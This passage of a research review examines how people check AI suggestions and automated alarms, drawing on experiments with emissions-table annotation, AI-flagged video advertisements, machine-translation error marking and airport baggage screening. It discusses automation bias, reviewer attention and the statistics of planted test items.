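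The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a live AI system, so that they could control which ones were wrong. They based the errors on mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project. Experts had already established the correct figures.

Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the researchers randomly varied three features of the task:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
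- After marking a suggestion wrong, participants either had to type the correct value or could simply move on.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

This makes eight versions of the task, with about 350 people in each. Only the last seven tables count towards the results. These came in random order, and everyone saw four wrong suggestions and three right ones among them.

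Accuracy is the share of the seven suggestions that a person judged correctly. The correction rate is the share they marked wrong, whether or not the form asked for a new value. Beck and colleagues also measured how many of the four wrong suggestions people accepted and how many of the three right ones they rejected. Accepting everything would give an accuracy of 43%, and rejecting everything would give 57%.

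The value people typed did not affect their accuracy score, so someone who replaced a wrong figure with another wrong figure still got credit. The experiment therefore measures how well people detected errors, not how accurate the final data would be.

### More missed errors, fewer false alarms

People who had to type corrections judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, while people who did not have to judged 66% correctly (p = 0.028). Those who had to type corrections marked fewer suggestions as wrong, so they accepted more of the wrong ones but rejected fewer of the right ones.

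Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives detailed regression results from an earlier version of the paper. The table below shows them converted into approximate percentage points, with each feature's effect averaged over the other two. Brackets show approximate 95% margins of error.

| | Accuracy | Correction rate | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
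|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed correction required | +0.6 (±1.1) | −5.8 (±1.5) | +4.7 (±2.1) | −7.2 (±1.5) |
| First three suggestions wrong | −0.3 (±1.1) | +0.3 (±1.5) | 0.0 (±2.1) | +0.7 (±1.5) |
| Bonus offered | 0.0 (±1.1) | +0.5 (±1.5) | −0.5 (±2.1) | +0.5 (±1.5) |

(The conversion assumes that people accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a third of the right ones, which fits the accuracy figures for individual tables.)

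Requiring a typed correction lowered the correction rate in all four combinations of the other two features, by about 4 to 9 points. Its effect on accuracy is less certain. The regression adjusts for time spent on the task, which could distort the comparison because typing corrections takes time. Since the researchers assigned the forms at random, the simple comparison of 68% with 66% probably gives the better estimate.

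Beck and colleagues describe the lower correction rate among people who had to type corrections as reduced engagement. But these people spent more time on the task and were at least as accurate as the others. Their greater reluctance to reject suggestions doesn't mean they paid less attention.

### One wrong figure on both forms

In one of the tables, a company reports Scope 3 emissions of 869 tonnes for 2019 and 533 for 2020. If the suggested figure for 2020 is 869, a reviewer who notices that it comes from the wrong column can click "Incorrect" on the simpler form and move on. On the other form, they must also type 533, which takes a few seconds because they already found the right number when they noticed the mistake.

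The difference is bigger if the reviewer is unsure. Suppose the number comes from the right cell, but a footnote suggests that it leaves out some of the company's buildings. On the simpler form, the reviewer can reject the number with one click. To reject it on the other form, they need a better number, which may require adding up several rows or may not be in the table at all. They can avoid that work by clicking "Correct".

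A short calculation shows whose decisions change. Let $p$ be the probability, in the reviewer's view, that the suggestion is wrong. Let $v$ be the value to them of a right judgement and $k$ the cost of supplying a correction. Rejecting is worthwhile if $pv - k$ is greater than $(1-p)v$, which means

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2v}$$

When rejecting a suggestion takes no extra work, the reviewer rejects any suggestion that is more likely wrong than right. If they must also correct it, and the effort offsets a fifth of the value of a right judgement, they reject only when they are more than 60% sure the suggestion is wrong. The extra work therefore changes their decision only when they are between 50% and 60% sure. They now accept those suggestions, some of which are wrong and some right, so they miss more errors and raise fewer false alarms.

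The results fit this account. In signal detection terms, the estimated effects correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.84 without the typing requirement and 0.91 with it, so people were about equally good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. With the requirement, their threshold for rejecting a suggestion was about 0.17 standard deviations higher. Survey researchers have long known that people similarly avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions.

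Looking for a correction may also have prevented some false alarms. Someone who doubts the figure of 533 and searches the table for a better one may find nothing and conclude that 533 was right. The experiment can't separate this benefit from reluctance to do extra work.

The drop in false alarms may also depend heavily on one table. For BlackBerry, the suggested figure was right, but only 21% of people accepted it. To recognise it as right, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, one based on the local grid's average emissions and the other on the company's own electricity contracts. Judging by the accuracy figures for the other tables, about four-fifths of all false alarms came from this one. With more ordinary tables, the typing requirement would have fewer false alarms to prevent, and the missed errors could outweigh the false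 alarms it prevented.

### Why early errors and the bonus made no difference

Beck and colleagues expected the first three suggestions to shape people's trust in the rest. They found no sign of this, and the margins in the table rule out all but small average effects. Excluding people who gave the same answer for all ten tables didn't change the result.

One likely reason is that participants got no feedback. In the noisy-image experiments, feedback taught people to rely more on the better classifiers. Here, people who saw three wrong suggestions had to spot the errors themselves to learn that the AI was unreliable. Those who missed the errors may have thought the AI was doing well. The table was also on the screen, so people could check each figure without deciding how far to trust the AI.

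An early impression could still have affected the first one or two of the later tables and then faded. Beck and colleagues couldn't check this, because their software did not record the order in which each person saw the tables.

A typical participant had about a 10% chance of winning a £0.75 bonus, so the bonus was worth about 7.5 pence on average for roughly nine minutes of work. That is far too little to test whether paying for vigilance keeps reviewers alert. People who doubted they could reach the top 10% had even less reason to try harder.

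In Beck's dissertation, the bonus seemed to make people correct less when they also had to type corrections, the opposite of what one would expect. But this appeared only among people whose first three suggestions were right. Among people whose first three were wrong, the bonus made almost no difference on either form. With so many combinations to compare, the result could easily be due to chance.

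Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already working hard and that the difficulty of the task limited their accuracy. The results by type of error partly support this:

| Error in the suggestion | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Right number for the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Number that breaks one of the rules | 31% |

Trying harder helps someone compare two digits, but it may not help much if they don't understand the rule. Some participants seem to have worked less hard than others. The fastest quarter were about 6 points less accurate than the rest and accepted wrong suggestions about 14 points more often. The other three quarters were about equally accurate, so extra time helped only up to a point. This is how time could matter even though its overall correlation with accuracy was close to zero. A larger bonus might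 have persuaded the fastest participants to slow down, although some may have been fast because they found the task confusing and gave up.

### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, Beck and colleagues invited people to a survey that included six questions about AI and automation. They presented the survey and the task as unrelated to make the survey less likely to influence how people worked. Of the 3,187 people who completed the survey, 1,230 went on to check the emissions tables. The task's other 1,554 participants had not taken the survey.

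People whose attitudes to AI were at least as favourable as the median accepted about 7 points more of the wrong suggestions than more sceptical people did (±3.3). They also rejected about 2.6 points fewer of the right ones (±2.3). They were about 2.7 points less accurate overall (±1.8). These estimates also come from the regression in Beck's dissertation, which allows for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

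Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics, but the dissertation's figures don't clearly support that ranking. The largest accuracy gap between ethnic groups was almost three times the gap between the two attitude groups, and the gap between the fastest workers and the rest was more than twice the attitude gap. These comparisons depend partly on how researchers divide people into groups. The later version of the paper splits people by attitude into quarters instead of halves, which could show a larger difference between the extremes.

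The researchers did not assign people their attitudes to AI, so scepticism may not be why the sceptics were more accurate. Sceptics might also be more careful readers or more used to working with numbers. If so, teaching other reviewers to distrust AI would not make them as accurate.

Scepticism was also unusually useful in this task because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. If the sceptics' advantage on wrong suggestions and their disadvantage on right ones stayed the same with a better AI, they would be more accurate overall only when the AI was wrong more than about 27% of the time. With an AI that was right on 90% of figures, the people who liked AI would be ahead by 1 to 2 points. The 27% figure is very uncertain, but the sceptics' overall advantage must shrink as the AI improves.

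People who skipped the survey performed about as well as the more favourable half of respondents. An organisation that hires from the same pool without asking about attitudes should therefore expect results closer to that half's. Testing applicants on figures with known answers would probably select reviewers better than a questionnaire, because it measures the skill directly and applicants can't pass by claiming to be sceptical.

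### Making acceptance and rejection equally costly

Beck and colleagues propose that one group of people should judge the suggestions and another should correct those the first group rejects. They did not test this arrangement, but people using the simpler form judged suggestions without correcting them, as the first group would, so the results from that form give some idea of what would happen.

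Of 100 suggestions in the study's mix, 57 would be wrong. People who had to type corrections would miss about 20 of these, and people who only judged the suggestions would miss about 18. Leaving the corrections to a second person would therefore catch only 2 or 3 more errors, and that person would have to look at about 55 of the 100 suggestions, including about 16 that were right. The second person could also restore the figures that the first reviewer had wrongly rejected, so the final data might improve by more than this.

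Another possible remedy is to ask for evidence when people accept a suggestion as well as when they reject it. For example, reviewers could be required to click on the table cell that supports their answer. Accepting and rejecting would then take similar effort, and reviewers looking for the cell might notice that a figure came from the wrong year. This would help less with errors that depend on a rule the reviewer doesn't understand. If the AI were very accurate, reviewers would spend nearly all of the extra effort confirming figures that were already right.

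The form could instead ask for all the judgements before asking for any corrections. Reviewers who did not expect the second step would have no reason to avoid rejecting suggestions, but daily users would learn to expect it. Making the correction optional would avoid that problem, and reviewers who already knew the right value could still enter it. Beck and colleagues tested none of these alternatives. They only tested dropping the requirement to type a correction, which made people catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

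### Longer tasks, subjective answers and expert reviewers

Ten tables may be too few to show the full effect of the extra work. Typing a correction is a minor nuisance in a nine-minute task, but someone who checks hundreds of figures a day might become much less willing to do it.

The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed accuracy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included such a comparison in an experiment where 410 people labelled material that allowed several plausible answers. AI suggestions made people more confident but not faster. Making it extra work to reject a suggestion might discourage disagreement even more in that kind of task, because no number in a table can prove the suggestion wrong.

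Experts might respond differently from online workers. An accountant who knows how companies report emissions could often supply the right figure immediately, so rejecting a suggestion would take less work. The accountant would also be more likely to notice a broken rule. But experts who are short of time might be just as keen to avoid extra steps.

It's also unclear whether experts treat an AI's mistakes differently from a person's. To test this, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score and varied whether the label attributed the score to a person or an AI. Beck and colleagues told all their participants that the suggestions came from an AI. Varying the label in the same way would show whether the participants who liked AI trusted it in particular or were just less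 inclined to question any figure.

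## Reviewing generated advertisements with flags shown or hidden

Unlike the emissions experiment, a November 2026 study of AI-generated video advertisements included people who worked without AI suggestions. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) had five internal reviewers check 120 ads with AI flags shown. Two people later checked 60 of those ads with the flags hidden. The researchers work for Anoki AI, which sells software for generating video ads, so they were assessing their own employer's review system. They are not the Agarwal group that ran the radiology and fact-checking experiments.

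In the 60 ads, reviewers who saw flags marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, compared with 26% for reviewers who didn't see them. The flags may have kept reviewers attentive or shown them defects they would have missed. Reviewers may also have copied the flags without checking them.

### How one review works

The 120 ads contain 562 scenes and advertise 20 products. AI-generated video often gets product details wrong. In a beard trimmer ad, for example, a see-through battery chamber replaces the ridged wheel that sets the length.

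Several AI models, which Agarwaal and colleagues call judges, check each ad first. The product judge compares every scene with the seller's catalogue photos, and the script judge compares the narration with the product listing. Other judges check scene quality, pronunciation and sound. Each flag marks the scene or line with the suspected problem.

A person then reviews the ad:

1. The reviewer plays the ad. They can't submit the review until nearly all of it has played.
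2. They say whether the product looks right. If it doesn't, they pick the scenes where it is wrong and can add details, such as a wrong shape or garbled text.
3. They vote for or against every flag about the product. A vote in favour automatically writes the problem into their answer.
4. They add any problems that the judge missed.
5. They do the same for scene quality, pronunciation, sound, script and captions, and submit the review.

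Reviewers have to vote on each flag, so they can't ignore it. Accepting and rejecting both take one vote, whereas Beck and colleagues made some participants type a correction to reject a figure. But accepting a flag is easier than reporting a new problem, which the reviewer has to notice and locate. Reviewers can also vote without looking at the scene, or play an ad without watching it.

If reviewers miss a defect, shoppers see the wrong product, and if they accept a false flag, someone may replace a scene that was fine.

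### What changed when the flags were hidden

One of the two people who worked without flags had never seen the ads ("newcomer" in the table). The other had reviewed the same 60 ads with flags about two weeks earlier ("returning reviewer").

| Share marked as a problem | Flags in the main round? | Newcomer, flags hidden | Returning reviewer, flags hidden | Majority in the main round | Anyone in the main round |
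|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, by scene | yes | 33% | 19% | 58% | 67% |
| Script, by line | yes | 3% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Caption placement | no | 13% | 16% | 5% | 17% |
| Caption relevance | no | 5% | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The returning reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with flags shown and 19% with flags hidden. The same person did both reviews, so a difference in strictness between reviewers can't explain the gap. Remembering the flags would probably have narrowed it. But the review without flags came second, so boredom with the ads may have contributed to the lower figure.

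The reviewers' marks without flags are a poor guide to which scenes were defective. On the product question, the newcomer and the returning reviewer agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The returning reviewer's two sets of marks agreed with a kappa of 0.22.

Reviewers in the main round saw no flags about captions, so the caption results help show whether flags made people more attentive in general. If they did, these reviewers should have found more caption problems than people working without flags. Judging by the last two columns, a typical reviewer in the main round marked about 8% of captions for placement, while the two people working without flags marked 13% and 16%.

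Review times followed a similar pattern. Reviewers in the main round typically spent 7 seconds on caption placement and 65 seconds on the script, while the newcomer spent 30 and 43. The flags seem to have led reviewers to put more effort into the questions that had them and less into one that didn't. But these comparisons involve different people, and the newcomer may just have cared more about captions.

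### Did reviewers copy the flags?

The extra product marks were mostly on flagged scenes. Without seeing the flags, the newcomer marked 36% of the scenes the judge had flagged, and the returning reviewer marked 26%. In the main round, most reviewers accepted 75% of the product flags.

On the 60 ads, the returning reviewer marked all seven lines that the script judge had flagged when the flags were visible, but only one of those lines when the flags were hidden. That could still be a result of careful checking, because a flag can draw attention to an error that is easy to overlook. In a smartwatch ad, for example, the strap buckle is bright silver instead of dark blue. The script judge flagged a suitcase ad for calling the case "unbreakable" when the listing said only that it was tough and scratch-resistant. Without the flag, a reviewer would have to remember the listing or read it again to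 catch the error.

The strongest evidence that reviewers didn't simply copy the flags comes from pronunciation. In the main round, they rejected 153 of 187 pronunciation flags (82%). In a separate test on 208 lines from an earlier version of the narration software, people who heard only the audio agreed with 28 of the judge's 90 flags, so most pronunciation flags were probably wrong.

Pronunciation is unusually easy to check, because the reviewer only has to listen to one line. For a product flag, they may have to compare a moving object with several photographs, so the same person could check pronunciation flags carefully and accept product flags on trust.

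People can also pay attention and still follow suggestions too readily. In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, participants failed about 12% of the comprehension questions, with no significant difference between those who saw AI suggestions and those who did not. Yet the suggestions strongly changed the labels people chose, and the AI appeared more accurate when the researchers used those labels to score it. The 75% acceptance rate could likewise overstate the accuracy of Anoki's product judge.

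Two studies of machine translation tested attention and copying more directly. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), professional translators marked errors in English-to-German translations. They marked 0.45 errors per segment of about 18 words without flags, and 1.63 with flags from a GPT-4 system, close to the 1.51 that the system itself flagged.

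The researchers also planted unflagged errors in some translations, for example by inserting the words "squirrels are never" into a sentence about a meeting. Translators with flags marked 71% of these errors, and translators without flags marked 56%. Because these errors had no flags to copy, the difference suggests that flags on other errors made translators look harder, or at least made them more willing to mark what they saw. But translators with flags were less likely to give the damaged version a lower overall score than the original (76% of cases, against 86%). The planted errors were also glaring, so the result may not apply to subtler errors in advertisements, such as a buckle of the wrong colour.

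Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested the opposite mistake by adding false error marks to translations. Professional translators left an average of 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German, but one translator left 79% unchanged. An average can therefore hide a few reviewers who accept most false marks, and a company with five reviewers could easily have one.

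### Fading marks over a session

Changes in the returning reviewer's work over time also support the attention explanation. Without flags, this reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20. Median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, the share of scenes marked stayed roughly steady.

The last ads were probably no better than the first. The order cycled through the 20 products, so each group of 20 ads covered all of them. The majority in the main round marked 56%, 54% and 62% of scenes in the same three groups of ads.

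However, a reviewer who had stopped looking and was copying three-quarters of the flags would also mark about as many scenes at the end of the session as at the start. A steady number of marks is evidence of attention only if the reviewer is still accepting the right flags.

The newcomer's rate of marking scenes didn't drop much either, even as reviews got faster. Without flags, this person marked 31% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 37% in the next 20 and 30% in the last 20, while median review time fell from 4.3 minutes to 2.5. The recorded times start with the first answer, which is about the product, so they leave out any time spent looking at the product before judging it.

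The decline in marks comes from one reviewer, and the fall from 25% to 12% amounts to only about a dozen scenes. Compared with the main round's marks on the same ads, the decline was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Agarwaal and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely. The reviewer's total marks on all questions fell more clearly (p < 0.001), but the reviewer was also seeing every ad for the second time.

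Flags could still plausibly help by reminding people that defects exist. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an AI agent's work. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if reminders wear off that fast, frequent flags could help by renewing them. In the translation study by Zouhar and colleagues, translators made as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning.

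### Can 75% acceptance be right when only 46% of flags are?

Four people had earlier labelled a separate set of scenes without seeing any flags. They judged 29 of 120 scenes defective. The product judge flagged 26 of these, a recall of 90%. It also flagged 30 of the 91 clean scenes, so only 26 of its 56 flags were right, a precision of 46%.

If 46% of the flags in the main round were right and reviewers accepted 75%, at least 29 of every 100 flags were false ones that reviewers accepted. But precision depends on prevalence, the share of scenes that are really defective. If $\pi$ is prevalence, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the share of clean scenes that the judge flags, then

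$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With more defective scenes, there are more real defects to flag and fewer clean scenes to flag by mistake. If the judge kept the same 90% recall and continued to flag 33% of clean scenes, the results would be:

| Scenes that are defective | Scenes flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24%, as in the labelled set | 47% | 46% |
| 40% | 56% | 64% |
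| 60% | 67% | 80% |
| 65% | 70% | 83% |

Reviewers marked the product as wrong in 60% of the scenes in the main round. If the product really was wrong that often, about 80% of the flags would be right, and accepting 75% of them would be reasonable. But these reviewers had seen the flags. If they copied false ones, the 60% counts their mistakes as real defects and is too high.

The number of flags gives an estimate of the defect rate that doesn't depend on the reviewers. The judge flagged 70% of the scenes in the main round, and at its earlier error rates it would flag that many if about 65% were defective. This supports the idea that the main round had a much higher defect rate than the labelled set. But the estimate assumes that the judge flagged clean scenes at the same rate in both sets, and products with small print or intricate parts could produce more false flags. If only 24% of the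 scenes in the main round were defective, the judge could still have flagged 70% of all scenes by flagging 64% of the clean ones, and only 31% of its flags would be right.

The labels are also uncertain. Agarwaal and colleagues left out 26 scenes where the labellers' votes were split, and these were probably hard cases. They also acknowledge that the labellers missed subtle defects. If so, some of the 30 "false" flags were right, and the judge's precision was higher than 46% even on the labelled scenes.

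People who worked without flags found similar shares of defective scenes in both sets, 24% in the labelled set and an average of 26% in the 60 ads. If 65% of the scenes in those ads were actually defective, the two reviewers working alone caught at most about 40% of the defects on average. But this calculation assumes that the labellers, who also had no flags, caught nearly all the defects in their set. They may have been more careful because they had fewer questions to answer, or because two or more people labelled most scenes. If they were not more careful, the calculation depends on labels that probably miss many defects too.

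Given the prevalence, careful reviewers could have accepted 75% of the flags, but the main round has no independent labels for checking whether these reviewers were careful.

### Choosing recall over precision

Agarwaal and colleagues tuned the product judge to catch nearly every defect, even at the cost of many false flags. They also calculated what would happen on the 120 labelled scenes if the judge flagged a scene only when it was more certain:

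| Setting | Flags | Defects caught | False flags | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the study | 56 | 26 | 30 | 3 |
| At least 70% of flags right | 21 | 15 | 6 | 14 |
| At least 85% of flags right | 8 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The setting they used catches 11 more defects than the middle setting but also adds 24 false flags. It is the better choice if catching one more defect is worth more than dealing with about two false flags. That condition is easily met if reviewers can check a flag in a few seconds and reject it when it is false. Zouhar and colleagues likewise chose their translation system because removing a wrong flag is faster than searching a whole text for missed errors.

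The argument is weaker if reviewers accept false flags, because extra recall then also means more good scenes sent for repair. Too many false flags may also teach people to ignore flags altogether, which *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) describes as the "cry-wolf effect". The pronunciation judge's flags might be the most likely to be ignored, because the reviewer rejected most of them and still had to vote on each one.

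Developers can't always get both high recall and high precision. OpenAI faced the same trade-off with CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that models catching more real bugs also tended to report more imaginary ones.

Reviewers need to look beyond the flags even when recall is high. The product judge missed 3 of the 29 labelled defects, and the pronunciation judge missed 15 of 43 mispronounced lines. In one suitcase ad from an early pilot, two extra pairs of wheels stuck out beside the combination lock. The product judge passed the scene, but the scene-quality judge flagged it, and the reviewer marked the product as wrong. Captions had no flags in the main round, so reviewers had to find every caption problem themselves.

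Reviewers may be less likely to do this when most problems already have flags. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence from aviation and monitoring tasks that people act on an automated system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, translators marked no errors in 88% of the segments where the AI had found none. The researchers take this as a sign that the AI missed little, but the translators may also have looked less closely at those segments.

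People sometimes look beyond the flags, though. In the translation study by Riley and colleagues, the AI systems flagged far fewer errors than people found on their own. Translators who started from those flags marked roughly two more errors for every one already flagged. They were professionals who did this work regularly, and the flags were sparse enough for them to see that many were missing. Reviewers who see a flag on 70% of scenes have less reason to suspect that any are missing.

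### Separating attention from copying

Agarwaal and colleagues propose a crossover experiment, in which each reviewer works on some ads with flags and others without. Half of the reviewers should start with flags and half without, so that boredom and practice affect both conditions equally. Each reviewer should see each ad only once, so that remembering an ad doesn't affect the comparison. Using many more than two reviewers would also show whether fading is common or was specific to one person.

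A crossover alone would show how much flags change people's marks, but not whether the extra marks are right. For that, several people would first need to compare every scene closely with the catalogue photos, without flags, and settle their disagreements instead of dropping the disputed scenes. The researchers could then hide some right flags and add some false ones at random, as in the two translation studies:

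| Scene | If flags keep attention up | If reviewers copy flags |
|---|---|---|
| Defective, flag hidden while other flags are shown | reviewers catch more defects than with no flags at all | reviewers catch no more, or fewer |
| Clean, false flag added | reviewers usually reject the flag | reviewers often accept it |

Both could happen at once, and the two kinds of scene would measure them separately. Flags might also help more narrowly, by pointing out defects that reviewers then confirm for themselves. In that case, reviewers would reject false flags but catch no more unflagged defects than they would with flags hidden.

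The researchers should spread both kinds of scene across the session. If a reviewer accepted more and more false flags while their marks stayed steady, they would be copying more and paying less attention.

Such an experiment would need about 160 independent decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Zouhar and colleagues found (71% versus 56%). It would need more in practice, and still more to measure a change over the session.

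## Baggage screening and code review: attention over long queues

The advertisement reviewer whose marks declined over one session had only 60 short videos to check. Airport security officers and programmers review items for years, and most of those items have no serious problems. Airports hide test items in the queue to check whether officers are still paying attention. Software companies mostly check attention through reviewers' comments, approvals and other records.

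### How screeners resolve alarms

Many airport X-ray machines include an explosives detector, which draws a red frame around anything in a bag that might be explosive. In some countries, a security screener then studies the image and decides whether the alarm is right. Many airports allow 15 seconds for this. If the screener suspects a threat, a colleague tests the bag for traces of explosive or opens it. Other countries send every bag with an alarm straight to that search. Under both systems, the screener also has to look for guns and knives, which the detector isn't designed to find.

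Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on a simulated version of the task. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre, gives the results for three simulated detectors:

| Detector | Explosives marked | Harmless bags marked | Alarms that were right | Alarms screeners followed |
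|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Weak | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The first two detectors are equally good at telling explosives from harmless items, with a $d'$ of about 1.9, but the second requires stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

CASRA may be right that screeners follow alarms more when the alarms are right more often, but the last two columns, which it bases this on, are weak evidence for it. Following an alarm here means reporting a threat in a marked bag. More of the second detector's marked bags contained explosives, so even screeners who ignored the red frames would have reported more threats in those bags. Screeners who made no mistakes would have followed 30%, 50% and 30% of the alarms, almost exactly what these screeners did, so the percentages can't show whether these screeners followed the right alarms.

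The results are more worrying for bare explosives, which have no wires, battery or detonator and can look like a harmless lump of organic material. With the sensitive detector, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. If the detector marked 86% of these explosives, screeners could have caught at most about 57% of them, even by finding every one it missed. Complete bombs are easier to recognise, and screeners caught 79% to 88% of them, far more than the two less sensitive detectors would have caught alone.

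In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an overview for general readers, reports that screeners with AI assistance are often less accurate overall than the AI alone. In the Swiss experiment, this comparison depends on the type of threat and on how much false alarms matter. The sensitive detector alone would have sent 20% of harmless bags to a second search. Screeners cleared most of these, so their final false alarm rate was only slightly higher than without a detector, but they also cleared some bags that contained explosives.

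Two later experiments tested what happens when the detector misses something. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, hid bombs inside laptops and other electronic devices. The detector marked 75% of the bombs and 9% of the harmless images. It helped screeners find bombs when the devices went through the machine separately. When the devices stayed inside packed bags, screeners ignored many alarms and missed many bombs. Screeners also missed most of the bombs that the detector did not mark, which the researchers attribute to relying too much on the detector. But no group searched packed bags without a detector, so screeners might have missed many of the bombs in those bags anyway.

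*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with ordinary bombs. The detector again marked 75% of them, with a 7% false alarm rate, and the 99 screeners in the analysis caught 90% to 93%. They must have found at least 60% of the bombs the detector missed. But some alarms marked a harmless spot in a bag that had a knife somewhere else. Screeners who saw such alarms caught about 8 percentage points fewer knives than those who saw only ordinary false alarms. The problem did not show in their response times, because they took about as long over each image.

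### Rare threats and frequent false alarms

Real bombs almost never appear at a checkpoint, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe and colleagues described this effect in 2005, and in 2013 they found it in newly trained airport screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) cites this research and attributes the misses to a change in how readily people report a threat. Someone who rarely finds a threat needs stronger evidence before stopping a bag, and might also end the search sooner.

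Signal detection theory shows how much a change in threshold alone could matter. Suppose a screener has a $d'$ of 3, which is very good, and always uses the threshold that gives the most right answers:

| Images with a threat | Threats missed | Harmless images reported |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 42% | 0.3% |

The screener is equally good at telling threats from harmless items in every row. When threats are rare, though, a doubtful image is nearly always harmless, so clearing it is usually right. This would be a sensible policy if missing a bomb were no worse than searching a bag unnecessarily. If missing a bomb is 49 times as bad, the best threshold with threats in 2% of images is the same as the one in the first row. (The table is a calculation, and real screeners may adjust their threshold less.)

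People miss rare threats even without a detector. This is different from the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms because most of them are false. The cry-wolf effect applies only to items with an alarm and depends on the share of alarms that are correct. Reducing false alarms would make the alarms more believable without making threats less rare.

The two problems tend to occur together, because rare threats lower precision. In the 2020 experiment, the detectors' hit rates, false alarm rates and precision imply that 8% or 9% of images contained explosives. At real checkpoints, planted images and other tests put simulated explosives in only 1% to 2% of images. At those rates, 4% to 8% of the sensitive detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 11% to 20% for the detector with fewer false alarms. Screeners could therefore dismiss more true alarms at work than they did in the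 experiment.

CASRA recommends that when fewer than half of the alarms are right, screeners be clearly instructed to send every marked bag to a second search. Airports could probably do this without extra staff if alarms affected about 5% of bags, but 20% would be impractical. An airport might therefore do better with the less sensitive detector. If that detector marked 60% of bare explosives and every alarm led to a search, it would catch slightly more of them than screeners who resolve the sensitive detector's alarms themselves, who catch at most 57%. Newer detectors that use CT scans may make this choice unnecessary, because they could combine a high hit rate with a false alarm rate below 5%.

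### Planting threats in live images

Many airports insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. This raises the share of images that contain a threat to about 2–4%. It also gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise rarely get, and lets the airport measure each screener's catch rate. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

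These catch rates are less precise than they look. Suppose a screener catches 80 of 100 planted threats. The catch rate is 80%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

If a screener catches 80 of 100 planted threats, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. A colleague who catches 70 of 100 might be just as good. Even this rough estimate takes 5,000 images if 2% of them contain a planted threat. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, an airport would need about 290 planted threats before the fall and 290 after it, or about 29,000 images in all. It could collect that many fairly quickly for a whole team, but much more slowly for one person.

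A larger sample doesn't help if screeners can recognise the planted images. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from a European airport, where screeners caught 88% of planted threats. After correcting for the disproportionate number of missed threats in the sample, they found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat that no terrorist would leave so exposed, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

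Screeners at work probably notice fewer of these flaws, because the raters had an hour of instruction on what to look for. When the researchers asked only whether the threat looked artificial, the figure was 14%. But even a modest number of obvious images can inflate the catch rate. If 34 of the 100 planted threats in the example were so obvious that the screener caught them all, the other 46 catches came from 66 realistic images, and the catch rate on those would be about 70% rather than 80%.

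Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the catch rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. The rate is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more planted threats also do better on a separate certification test. Airports could make the images more realistic by planting more threats inside bags, where only 8% looked unrealistic, and fewer among loose items in trays, where 65% did. They would still need some in trays so that screeners keep checking the trays.

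Even a realistic planted fault may be easier or harder to find than the real ones. In software, for example, a company might plant simple coding errors when its real problem is misunderstood requirements. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio that would reveal such a difference:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of real faults missed}}{\text{share of planted faults missed}}$$

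If reviewers miss 20% of planted faults but 50% of real ones, $\rho$ is 2.5, and the catch rate on planted faults makes the review look much better than it is. Airports can hardly measure this ratio because they see so few real bombs. A software company could estimate it by having experts closely examine a random sample of changes that passed review.

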